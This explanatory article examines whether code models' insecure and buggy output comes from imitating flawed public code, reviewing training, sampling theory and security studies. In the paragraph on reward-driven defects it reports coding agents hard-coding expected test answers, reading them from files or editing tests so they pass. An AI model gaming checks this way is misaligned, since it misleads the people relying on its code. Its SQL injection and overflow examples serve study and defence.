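# Do code models write insecure and buggy code because public code contains it?

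## How base code models are trained, and what counts as imitation

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It learns from large collections of existing code, most of it from public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on websites such as GitHub. Public code contains bugs and some flaws that an attacker could exploit, and so does the code that models write. Since 2021, when OpenAI introduced its model Codex and GitHub built the coding assistant Copilot on it, researchers have tried to work out how far the faults in the training code explain the faults in the models' code.

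### From public code to a completion

The first step is to collect the code. Xu, Alon and colleagues trained a model called PolyCoder from scratch at Carnegie Mellon University and described how they collected its code in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022). In October 2021 they copied GitHub repositories that had at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks or marks of approval), covering 12 programming languages. They then removed very large files, very short files and exact duplicates, which cut the total from 38.9 million files to 24.1 million.

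Nothing in that procedure checks whether the code works. For the open model StarCoder, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, also had 18 volunteers look through samples of files. The volunteers checked that each file looked like normal code written by a person, rather than data or machine-generated text, so a login page with a security hole could pass.

In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and the process repeats a very large number of times. Training has no separate signal for correctness, so it raises the probability of buggy lines just as it does for sound ones. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

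A base model writes code using the same next-token prediction. It picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again until it reaches a stopping point. Everything the model sees before it writes (earlier code, comments, instructions) is its context, and the code it adds is a completion. The lower a setting called temperature, the more strongly the model favours the most probable tokens. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that this matters for security because such a model gives the most likely completion, which is not necessarily the best one.

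### Codex, Copilot and the open base models

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They took OpenAI's GPT models, which had already learned from general text, and trained them further on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, 159 gigabytes after filtering. They call this step fine-tuning, but the Codex of that paper belongs with the base models because it was still learning only to predict the next token of existing code.

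Copilot is a product built around a model. GitHub (2021) launched it as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. According to the preview's web page, *Your AI pair programmer*, an extension in the programmer's editor sent comments and code to a GitHub service, which used Codex to suggest lines or whole functions. The service did not test its suggestions, and it used only part of any file longer than a few hundred lines. It ran what Chen and colleagues call a "distinct production version" of Codex, with default settings that GitHub did not disclose. A study of the 2021 Copilot therefore measures a model together with choices about context and sampling that outsiders could not inspect. Much of the debate still relies on results from Codex and that first Copilot, though they are now dated.

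Several later studies use open base models such as PolyCoder, whose weights anyone can download and run with known settings. *CodeGen* (2022) introduced a family of models trained first on a mostly English dataset, then on code in six languages, and then on a large body of Python, with a version released for each stage. The first version of StarCoder was trained on a trillion tokens of permissively licensed GitHub code, and the final version was trained further on 35 billion tokens of Python. StarCoder's training data are also public, so researchers can search them for a flaw the model has written. Its successor, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), drew on 67.5 terabytes of raw data, which its developers cut to about 3 terabytes.

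### What post-training changes

The models behind ChatGPT and the coding agents now in use have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or agent by training it on instructions, preferences or rewards. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one example. The team first trained the model on examples of good answers and successful agent work, filtering many of them by running the code. It then used reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model writes a program, a machine runs the program against unit tests (small checks that compare its output with the expected output), and training makes the kind of code that passes more likely. This trains the model to produce code that earns a reward, rather than to predict what a GitHub file would contain next. Some of the tasks asked for secure code.

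In 2026 the boundary between the two phases is blurry. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that frontier models now go through a stage between them called midtraining. In their recipe at NVIDIA, about 41% of the material came from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and the issues linked to them, 20% from whole repositories and 10% from records of AI agents at work. The Qwen Team's midtraining data also included text written by an earlier, post-trained Qwen model. A recent "base" model may therefore have learned some of its habits from other models rather than from human programmers. Unlike a plain file, a pull request also shows code before and after a change, and the change is often a repair.

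### One insecure completion

Suppose the context is the start of a function that looks up a user in a database. Here are two ways to complete it.

```python
# Context
def find_user(cursor, name):
    """Return the database rows for the user with this name."""

# Insecure completion
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()

# Safe completion
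    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The insecure version builds a command in SQL, the language of database queries, by joining strings. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives the attack string `name' OR 'a'='a`. If a visitor types it into the name field, the condition becomes `name = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`, which is always true, so the database returns every user. The safe version passes the name as a separate value, which the database library treats as data whatever characters it contains. Both versions pass a unit test that looks up "alice", so studies of security cannot rely on ordinary tests.

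MITRE's *New to CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) as a community-developed list of software and hardware weakness types. Each type has a number, and SQL injection, the flaw above, is CWE-89. The list is a tree that runs from abstract types to specific ones, and one piece of code can fit several entries. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a C program that takes the length of a shopping list as input and reserves that much memory without checking the number. It fits CWE-20 (improper input validation), CWE-789 (memory allocation with an excessive size) and several others. The number of weaknesses a study reports therefore depends on how it counts them. A CWE label also does not establish that an attack on the finished program would succeed.

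Most studies find such flaws with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Common ones are CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. When Copilot wrote a login page with a query joined from strings, CodeQL reported it as CWE-89. Analysers can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. One that flags every joined query will wrongly flag a query whose joined value comes from a fixed list inside the program, which no visitor can change. Analysers often miss flaws that depend on what the program is for. Chen and colleagues note that rule-based tools do well on simple flaws and poorly on ones such as improper authorization, where the code lets someone do something they should not be allowed to do.

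The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how researchers count. In the study that found about 40% of Copilot's programs vulnerable, Pearce and colleagues marked a program as vulnerable only if the flaw was definite. If Copilot built a database query by joining strings but stopped before sending it to the database, they counted the program as safe. They also checked each program for only one type of weakness (CWE), so their figure probably understates how many programs had some flaw.

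Analysers may also find familiar human mistakes more easily than unusual new ones, because their rules describe mistakes that programmers are known to make. If so, a study that relies on them will make the faults in model code look more human than they are.

### Where a defect can come from

A model may build a query by joining strings because much public code does so in similar places. This is an imitated defect, since the model has accurately learned a bad pattern from its training data.

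A capability error arises when the model fails at the task although its training data favour correct code. Chen and colleagues asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to one number, subtracts 4 from two others and returns the product of all four. Codex left out one of the subtractions and did not compute the full product. These mistakes do not seem to copy any habit of public code. In a related test, each extra text operation chained into a request cut the success rate by a factor of about two to three, though each operation was simple. Errors of this sort have become much rarer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, at the first attempt, while *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the best later models above 95%.

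Post-training can add reward-driven defects, which become more likely because they helped to earn reward. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of this behaviour in coding agents, lists some of its forms: an agent can hard-code the expected test answers, read them from a file or edit the tests so that everything passes. The resulting code can pass those tests and fail on any other input. The Qwen Team saw related behaviour during reinforcement learning, when agents found ways to look up the known fix for a bug instead of working it out. To attribute hard-coded answers to reward, one would have to show that post-training made them more common, since a program that contains them is not proof by itself.

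The same line of code can have any of these origins. People often write loops that run one step too far, but a weak model might also make that mistake without having learned it from them. To rule out lack of skill, Chen and colleagues propose counting a model as capable of a task if a different prompt, or a little further training that adds no new ability, gets it to do the task. By that standard, a model that writes the safe query once the surrounding code is cleaner already had the skill. Repeated sampling is a rougher test. Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval problems when given 100 attempts at each, so it could sometimes solve many of the problems it failed at first, though one success in a hundred tries is weak evidence of skill.

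### What counts as imitation

Researchers use "imitation" for at least three things, and they leave different traces.

A model can reproduce a passage from its training data nearly word for word, including any flaws. Chen and colleagues mention that Codex might suggest passwords and other secrets from its training data. This form of imitation is the easiest to check when the data are open. Li and colleagues released StarCoder with a tool that searches the training set for passages the model may have copied.

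Presumably, a model more often repeats a common pattern. The variable names and the table are new, and no file in the training data contains the same function, but joining strings is already common in that data. A search for copied text would miss this kind of imitation, so the evidence has to come from comparing how often the unsafe and safe patterns occur in the training data with how often the model writes them.

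The model can also match the quality of the code in its context. If the earlier functions in a file are careless, it is more likely to write careless code, because code quality tends to be consistent within real files. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to complete insecure code with insecure code even when it was able to write secure code. The defect rate of a model that imitates in this way depends on the file it is working in.

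*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a model trained on public code "reproduces the insecurity of that corpus", and cites the 40% result for Copilot. That result is a count of flawed programs, which does not establish where the flaws came from. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested post-trained models, found that they consistently failed to guard memory allocation in C, and offers the lack of such guards in online C code as a likely reason. Telling the models to write secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average. However, the models caught 70 of 89 flaws when they reviewed their own code, which suggests that they did not simply lack the relevant knowledge. These results do not yet establish imitation, because post-training that never rewarded the guards could also explain their absence.

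To show that imitation causes a flaw, the evidence therefore has to show that the model would have written it less often if the public code had been cleaner and nothing else had changed. If imitation is the cause, the flaw should be common in the model's output where it is common in similar training code, and the base model should already write it. If the cause is lack of skill, the flaw should fade as models get stronger and return as tasks get harder, even where public code mostly avoids it. If the cause is the reward used in post-training, the post-trained model should write the flaw more often than its base model does.

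## What next-token training predicts about defects

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training file, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is zero bits if that probability was 100%, one bit if it was 50% and about 3.3 bits if it was 10%. Training lowers the average loss over all positions. Since the probability of a whole file is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, lowering this average makes the training files, taken together, more probable under the model.

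### Why the lowest loss means matching the data

Take again the function that looks up a user by name. Suppose that in 70% of the training files with this context the programmer joined strings, that in the other 30% the programmer passed the name separately, and that the two versions diverge at a single token. If the model gives the insecure version probability r, its average loss at that token is

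loss(r) = −0.7 log₂ r − 0.3 log₂(1 − r)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), so the loss is lowest at r = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. A model that gave the insecure version a probability of only 10% would write safer code, but its loss would be 2.37 bits. At 99%, the loss would be 2.00 bits.

The result holds for any number of options. The average loss is the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability no model can remove, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the data. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of the training data, meaning the proportions in which continuations follow each context. An ideal model sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, would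 join strings in 70% of these contexts.

Real models only approximate this minimum. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Training also puts only weak pressure on any one security choice, since assigning 50% to each version would add only 0.12 bits of loss, at one token among hundreds. A model that cannot distinguish two kinds of file will also tend to predict the same mix of safe and flawed code for both, so it will write the flaw too often in the cleaner kind. This is a capability error, because the data for that context favour the safe version.

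The best evidence on how well calibrated base models are comes from question answering. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They ran more than 650 such experiments on base and post-trained models. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, meaning that when about 70% of the samples agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Their explanation is that a model that gave 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities down, and pretraining probably corrects such a simple error.

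Calibration often failed after preference training or reinforcement learning, so the prediction applies only to base models. It also failed when base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, probably because a model cannot then predict its answer before it starts reasoning. Code that "joins strings" can be written in many ways, much as an answer to a question can be worded in many ways, so base code models may well be calibrated on it too. They are less likely to be calibrated on a flaw that arises from the interaction of many lines.

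### What temperature does to the proportions

Sampling at a low temperature makes a model write the more likely version of a piece of code even more often. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.2 the power is 5, so the insecure version's 0.7 becomes 0.168 and the safe version's 0.3 becomes 0.0024. After rescaling, the model writes the insecure version about 98.6% of the time. If the shares were 30% insecure and 70% safe, it would write the insecure version about 1.4% of the time.

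Low-temperature sampling complicates any comparison with public code. Suppose the data is 70% insecure in half of all contexts and 30% insecure in the other half. Public code is then 50% insecure overall. The output of a perfect imitator sampled at T = 0.2 is also 50% insecure overall, even though its rate in every context is far from the rate in the data. If the insecure version is more common in most contexts, the same imitator will write more flaws than the people it learned from. An overall rate that matches public code is therefore weak evidence that a model is imitating it, and a higher rate is weak evidence that it isn't.

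The number of ways to write each version also matters. Suppose 30% of queries are safe and all take one form, while the other 70% are insecure and split equally among three forms, at about 23% each. If all four forms diverge at the same token, sampling at T = 0.2 lowers the insecure share from 70% to about 46%. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, the insecure share falls to zero. If some forms share their opening tokens, the result depends on where they diverge, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

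### Context as evidence about the author

The proportions a model learns depend on the whole context, which includes clues about who wrote the file. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a good next-token predictor has to use such clues, and demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both. Each article has one author, and the articles aren't labeled by author type.

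Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier that used the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions.

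Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea in formal terms. When documents are consistent over long stretches, predicting the next token requires inferring a hidden property of the document, and the same inference lets a model pick up a pattern from its context later. For code, the rule is

P(next code | context) = sum over author types of P(next code | author type) × P(author type | context)

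Suppose 90% of files have careful authors, who check 80% of the inputs their programs receive, and 10% have careless authors, who check 20%. With no other information, the chance that an input goes unchecked is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. Suppose the context already contains two unchecked inputs. A careful author would leave both unchecked with probability 0.04, and a careless one with probability 0.64. Multiplying these by each group's share of files gives 0.036 and 0.064, so the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 64%. The chance that the next input is unchecked is then 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.8, or about 58%.

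| Unchecked inputs in the context | Chance that the author is careless | Next input unchecked, weighing both types | Next input unchecked, using only the likelier type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 80% |

Clean context can reduce defects much less here than flawed context increases them. Two checked inputs lower the chance of an unchecked one only from 26% to about 20%, because most authors were careful to begin with.

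The last column of the table covers the possibility, raised in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), that a model settles on the single most probable explanation instead of weighing several. Its behaviour would then jump rather than shift gradually as context accumulates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead uses a weighted sum over concepts that the model learned in pretraining. An experiment on code that used only one amount of flawed context could not distinguish the two accounts.

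The example also assumes that each file has one author, though many have several. "Author" here stands for anything that makes a file consistent, such as its age, its project or the tutorial someone copied. Andreas concedes that real models infer authors much less reliably than the toy network does, since real models sometimes contradict themselves within a document.

Flawed context could also make a model's code worse because it is too unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues considered this for Codex and thought it unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that they expected to be common there. The kinds of mistakes the model adds can help separate the two explanations. Unfamiliar input should lead to all sorts of mistakes, including ones that programmers rarely make, whereas inferring that the author is careless should lead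 to the kind that careless programmers make.

### Errors that clean data would not prevent

So far the flaws have come from the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that, under certain conditions, pretraining produces errors even when the training data contain none. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an erroneous set E, and assume that every training text is valid. They then set up a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are erroneous texts picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. Their theorem is

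output error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real texts above it.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in its output. If it gives an erroneous text a probability above the threshold, it will write that text with at least the threshold probability. If it puts many valid texts below the threshold, calibration still requires it to give all the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the data do. When valid texts are few compared with erroneous ones, they can account for only a little of that total, so most of it goes to erroneous texts.

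Birthdays are the standard example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model guess a date missing from the training data. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

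This is consistent with the result about the minimum. A model that matched an error-free distribution exactly would make no errors, but matching it would take a prohibitive amount of data. With less data, a calibrated model guesses where it has not learned the answer. A model can also be too limited for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the last two words to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and at least half its answers are wrong. A code model is in a similar position when the correct code depends on a line in a part of the file that is not in its input.

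*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, distinguishes one-off facts, which make errors unavoidable, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. The order of arguments in a function that only one project uses is a one-off fact, so we can expect a base model to guess it wrong. The safe way to pass a value to a database recurs in many files. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect errors there, and it does not offer a rival explanation for SQL injection.

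The assumptions fit code less well than birthdays. A function can have very many valid versions that differ only in names and layout, so |V|/|E| need not be small, and if it is large the bound is uninformative. The theorem also requires that the prompt and the response alone determine whether a response is an error. Many security flaws don't meet this condition, because the danger depends on whether an attacker controls a value set elsewhere in the program.

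A related line of theory, which began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), applies even less well to code. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) builds on that paper to show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Almost every function a code model writes is new, but the rules of the language and the conventions of its libraries make some new functions far more likely to be correct than others.

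Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out", where models repeat errors from their data, as a separate cause, and they expect flawed data to push error rates above their bounds. Their argument mainly shows that a mistake in a base model's code is not, on its own, evidence of a mistake in the training data.

### Bugs are usually less predictable than their fixes

In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) found that buggy code was less predictable to a language model than correct code. One might expect the reverse if public code is full of bugs. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. Their simple model predicted each token from a few neighbouring tokens, using counts from the project's other files and the rest of the same file. For every line they computed the average loss per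 token, which they call its entropy.

In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy than other lines. The repair lowered their entropy by 1.52 to 1.62 bits, so the tokens of the repaired code were on average about three times as probable. In Netty, a networking library, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the call cut the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34. The differences shrank when the researchers included larger fixes, perhaps because those also delete ordinary lines around the bug.

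This counts against the idea that base models simply favour bugs. Most bugs of this kind are slips, where the programmer departs from what they and everyone else usually write. A model that imitates the usual pattern will tend to avoid these slips, so imitation can make code more correct.

In one exception, a programmer copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line resembled code elsewhere in the project, so fixing it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits. The method also counts a line as buggy only if someone fixed it, so an insecure habit that a whole project shares and nobody has corrected counts as normal code. Ray and colleagues' result is therefore about slips, and it doesn't show whether models imitate bad habits such as building queries by joining strings.

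Larger models show the same tendency, though it is too weak to locate bugs reliably. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested InCoder, StarCoder and Code Llama on 395 historical Java bugs. When they ranked lines by entropy alone, a faulty line was among the top five for 116 bugs with InCoder, but for only 55 with StarCoder and 41 with Code Llama. Entropy was better at judging repairs. Among repairs that all passed the tests, it ranked the correct one first for 127 of 197 bugs. Some of that success may come from memorization, since the fixed versions of such projects are public. When asked to repair one of these bugs, GPT-4 cited the commit that had fixed it.

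Yang and colleagues also warn against treating predictable code as correct code. A model scores one token at a time, so it may assign a higher probability to several plain lines that are subtly wrong than to one dense line that is correct. The average advantage of fixes can disappear in code where people tend to make mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that, in bug-prone code, several models wrote buggy and correct completions about equally often.

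### Four predictions to test

If imitation explains the defects, a base model's flaw rates should track those in its training data, except that sampling at low temperature favors the most common patterns. A proper test would measure flaw rates separately by context, such as by library or by the age of the code. The model's flaw rate should vary with the rate in the training data across these contexts, even where the safe version is no harder to write.

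Given the code that led up to a programmer's known mistake, the model should also often write the same mistake, especially if similar code elsewhere contains it. Ray and colleagues' result limits this prediction, since it implies that the fix for an ordinary slip should usually be the more probable completion. If a model often repeated a rare slip, that would suggest it had memorised a file or lacked skill, rather than picked up a common habit.

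Flawed code in the context should make a model's completions worse, even on tasks it does well in a clean file, and more flaws in the context should lead to more in the completion. If the model is inferring a careless author, it should also introduce other flaws typical of such authors, whereas plain copying would repeat only the flaws already in the context.

Finally, a model trained on cleaner data should write cleaner code if nothing else changes. This is the most direct of the four tests. Imitated flaws should become rarer, while wrong guesses about one-off details should remain. Removing flawed files could even lead to more wrong guesses if those files held the only examples of a little-used library.

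## Security tests with written scenarios, from Codex to 2026

Researchers usually test a code model for security by writing the opening of a program and having the model finish it. They choose an opening that a programmer could naturally finish either safely or unsafely, such as a function that has to put a visitor's email address into a database query. They sample many completions, discard those that do not compile, and count how many of the rest contain the flaw they are testing for. The opening has no flaws, so the model must have added any they find. This measures how often a model writes a flaw when it has an easy chance to, but it does not show why.

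### Weak encryption settings in Codex

Chen and colleagues ran a narrow version of this test in 2021. They gave Codex models of several sizes five prompts asking for code that creates encryption keys or sets up a cipher, and collected about 30,000 samples. They then checked for two settings that cryptographers agree programmers should avoid: RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, which are too easy to break, and the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns in the data visible.

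Codex models of all sizes often chose these settings. Chen and colleagues had expected something like this, since a model might pick up "bad habits" from untrusted code. More surprisingly, the larger models were not reliably safer, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. If lack of skill were the cause, larger models should do somewhat better, and writing 2048 takes no more skill than writing 1024. Chen and colleagues therefore called this an alignment problem, meaning that the model doesn't do what the user wants even when it could.

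The evidence is limited, though. All of these models were weak by today's standards, two settings are a small sample of security problems, and Chen and colleagues did not report how often the weak settings appear in the training data. They suggested a larger study of common flaws, and Pearce and colleagues began one within weeks.

### Copilot in August 2021

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios for the preview version of Copilot and obtained 1,689 valid programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The 40% figure, still the most quoted in this field, combines results from three experiments.

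| Experiment | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 CWEs, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) | 24 |
| Variations on one SQL prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) | 4 |
| Hardware design, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) | 7 |

For the first experiment, the researchers took MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and dropped seven, mostly because nobody could judge them from a single file. They wrote three scenarios for each of the remaining 18 and asked Copilot for 25 suggestions per scenario. They checked most of the results with CodeQL and the rest by hand. In C, 258 of 513 programs were vulnerable (50%), compared with 219 of 571 in Python (38%). They also recorded whether Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable, because a novice is most likely to accept that one.

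The rates varied widely between weaknesses. In C, the function `malloc` allocates memory and returns a null pointer if it fails, and using that pointer can crash the program. Copilot left this risk in 58 of 66 programs. Only 12 of 63 programs were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralising any code in it. Rates also varied widely between scenarios for the same weakness. For integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type, 1 of 23 programs was vulnerable when the task was to generate a random number above 1,000, compared with 17 of 20 when it was to add up a quarter's sales.

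Some of these flaws look like outdated practice. When Copilot had to store a password, it often used the hash function MD5, or a single round of the newer SHA-256. Programmers once considered each good practice, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot kept using them because old, unmaintained code still contains them. Lack of skill wouldn't explain a preference for outdated standards, but brevity might, since these hashes are also among the shortest to write.

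Other flaws look more like lack of skill. Three scenarios tested whether Copilot would use memory that the program had already released. In two simple ones, 8 of 49 programs were vulnerable. Nine of 12 were vulnerable in the third, where the given code released the memory early under one condition and Copilot had to write the clean-up at the end. Copilot also had trouble writing valid Verilog, a language for designing chips that is much rarer on GitHub than C or Python. It confused two basic data types and mixed in keywords from a related language, and for one scenario it produced no valid program. Several of the hardware scenarios tested whether the code did what the comment described, so a "vulnerable" result there could mean only that Copilot had got the task wrong.

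### One database prompt and its variations

In the second experiment, Pearce and colleagues kept the task almost constant. Copilot had to write a function that removed an email address from all subscriptions in a database and returned the number removed. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were open to SQL injection. The researchers then made one change at a time, including these:

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
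|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Name the lead author of a very popular Python library as the file's author | 4 of 25 |
| Name the study's own lead author instead | 11 of 24 |
| Misspell words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
| Ask for the function "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Load the database password from outside the code | 8 of 25 |
| Add another database function, written safely | 0 of 18 |
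| Add another database function, written unsafely | 17 of 18 |

With so few programs per prompt, a difference such as 6 against 10 could easily be chance, so the results for author names and for the polite request for security are weak evidence. The effect of the neighbouring function is far too large to be chance. Copilot wrote the safe query every time the file already contained one, so a lack of ability cannot explain why it wrote the unsafe query in 17 of 18 programs when the neighbouring function was unsafe.

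Copilot might have inferred from the neighbouring function that a careless programmer wrote the file, or it might have copied the form of the nearest query. In another pair of scenarios in the study, Copilot had to check whether a user was a moderator. It hard-coded credentials in 11 of 22 programs, but in only 1 of 22 when the given code followed good practice by loading its database credentials from outside the program. The same good practice did not make the SQL queries safer (8 of 25 against 6 of 25), though a model that had inferred a careful author should have improved on both. These few samples better fit the explanation that Copilot copied the nearest relevant pattern, at least in 2021.

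### The replication in 2023

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios from 2021 on a newer version of Copilot and found that 112 of 411 programs, or 27%, were vulnerable. It gives the 2021 rate as 36.5%, but the original counts come to 38.4%. The difference comes from one scenario, which its table lists as 1 vulnerable program out of 22 and the original study lists as 11 out of 21. The table below uses the original counts for 2021.

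| Weakness | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | 23 of 65 | 0 of 47 |
| Poorly protected passwords | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| Unsafe unpacking of archives | 7 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 20 of 57 | 2 of 16 |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Operating system command injection | 15 of 23 | 10 of 22 |
| Upload of dangerous files | 32 of 63 | 12 of 36 |
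| Missing authentication | 16 of 55 | 21 of 44 |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

The check had changed for the first three rows, which show the steepest falls, so the results may not mean that the model had improved on some weaknesses and not on others. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for archives. These no longer worked with the newer CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues used different ones. For passwords, Majdinasab and colleagues chose not to consider hash strength, although a weak hash was the main fault that Pearce and colleagues had counted. Without these three rows, the overall rate was 34% in 2021 (149 of 438 programs) and 35% in 2023 (109 of 312).

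Some of the improvement was probably real. Majdinasab and colleagues noticed that the top suggestions now used better password hashing. GitHub had also announced in February 2023 that Copilot included a system to block common insecure patterns, such as hard-coded credentials and SQL injection. Such a filter changes what the user sees but not what the underlying model has learned, so a lower rate of insecure suggestions would not show that the model itself had become less likely to generate them.

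The 2023 version of Copilot is now as dated as the first one, and today's assistants have had far more post-training.

### Formal checking and newer models

*Broken by Default*, from April 2026, updates the design by testing seven post-trained models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with plain requests instead of unfinished code. Each model answered the same 500 requests, in five categories of 100, at temperature 0. A checker called COBALT then looked for risky patterns and passed some to Z3, a solver that searches for inputs that would trigger the fault.

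The checker flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, and rates for individual models ranged from 48% to 62%. Integer arithmetic had the highest rate, at 87%, followed by memory allocation at 67%. Cryptography had the lowest, at 25%. The solver found a triggering value for 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total, and the other flags are based only on patterns.

A typical flaw was this line of C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers:

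```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes. If n is 1,073,741,825 and the computer multiplies in 32 bits, the result wraps around from 4,294,967,300 to 4. The program then reserves room for one number and tries to write more than a billion. A safe program first checks that n is small enough, but none of the seven models did so consistently.

However, the proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most computers now calculate such sizes in 64 bits, where this value of n would not wrap around, so an attacker could not always use a flaw that the solver proves. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, who wrote the study, ran seven selected flaws, and six caused a real failure. They also founded the company that makes the checker. Much of the headline rate depends on the choice of checker. On an earlier set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while Semgrep and Bandit together flagged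 7.6%.

Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned to omit the guard from C code online, but they give no count to support this. If they are right, sampling at temperature 0 would make the omission look more common than it is in the training data.

The newest models write insecure code much less often, at least on some tests. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran generated programs through functional and security tests and measured the share of working programs that failed the security tests. For 11 open models, the share was between 24% and 60% on 899 tasks. On a separate set of 80 tasks, it was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models were presumably also trained on large amounts of public code, so insecure patterns learned from that code do not have to persist in the finished model.

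### Asking for secure code

If models know how to write secure code but write insecure code out of habit, asking for secure code should help. *Broken by Default* gave five models the same 50 requests twice, the second time with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The instruction produced a gain of 4 percentage points, or 10 programs out of 250, but barely changed the memory flaws. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, GPT-4o by 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse.

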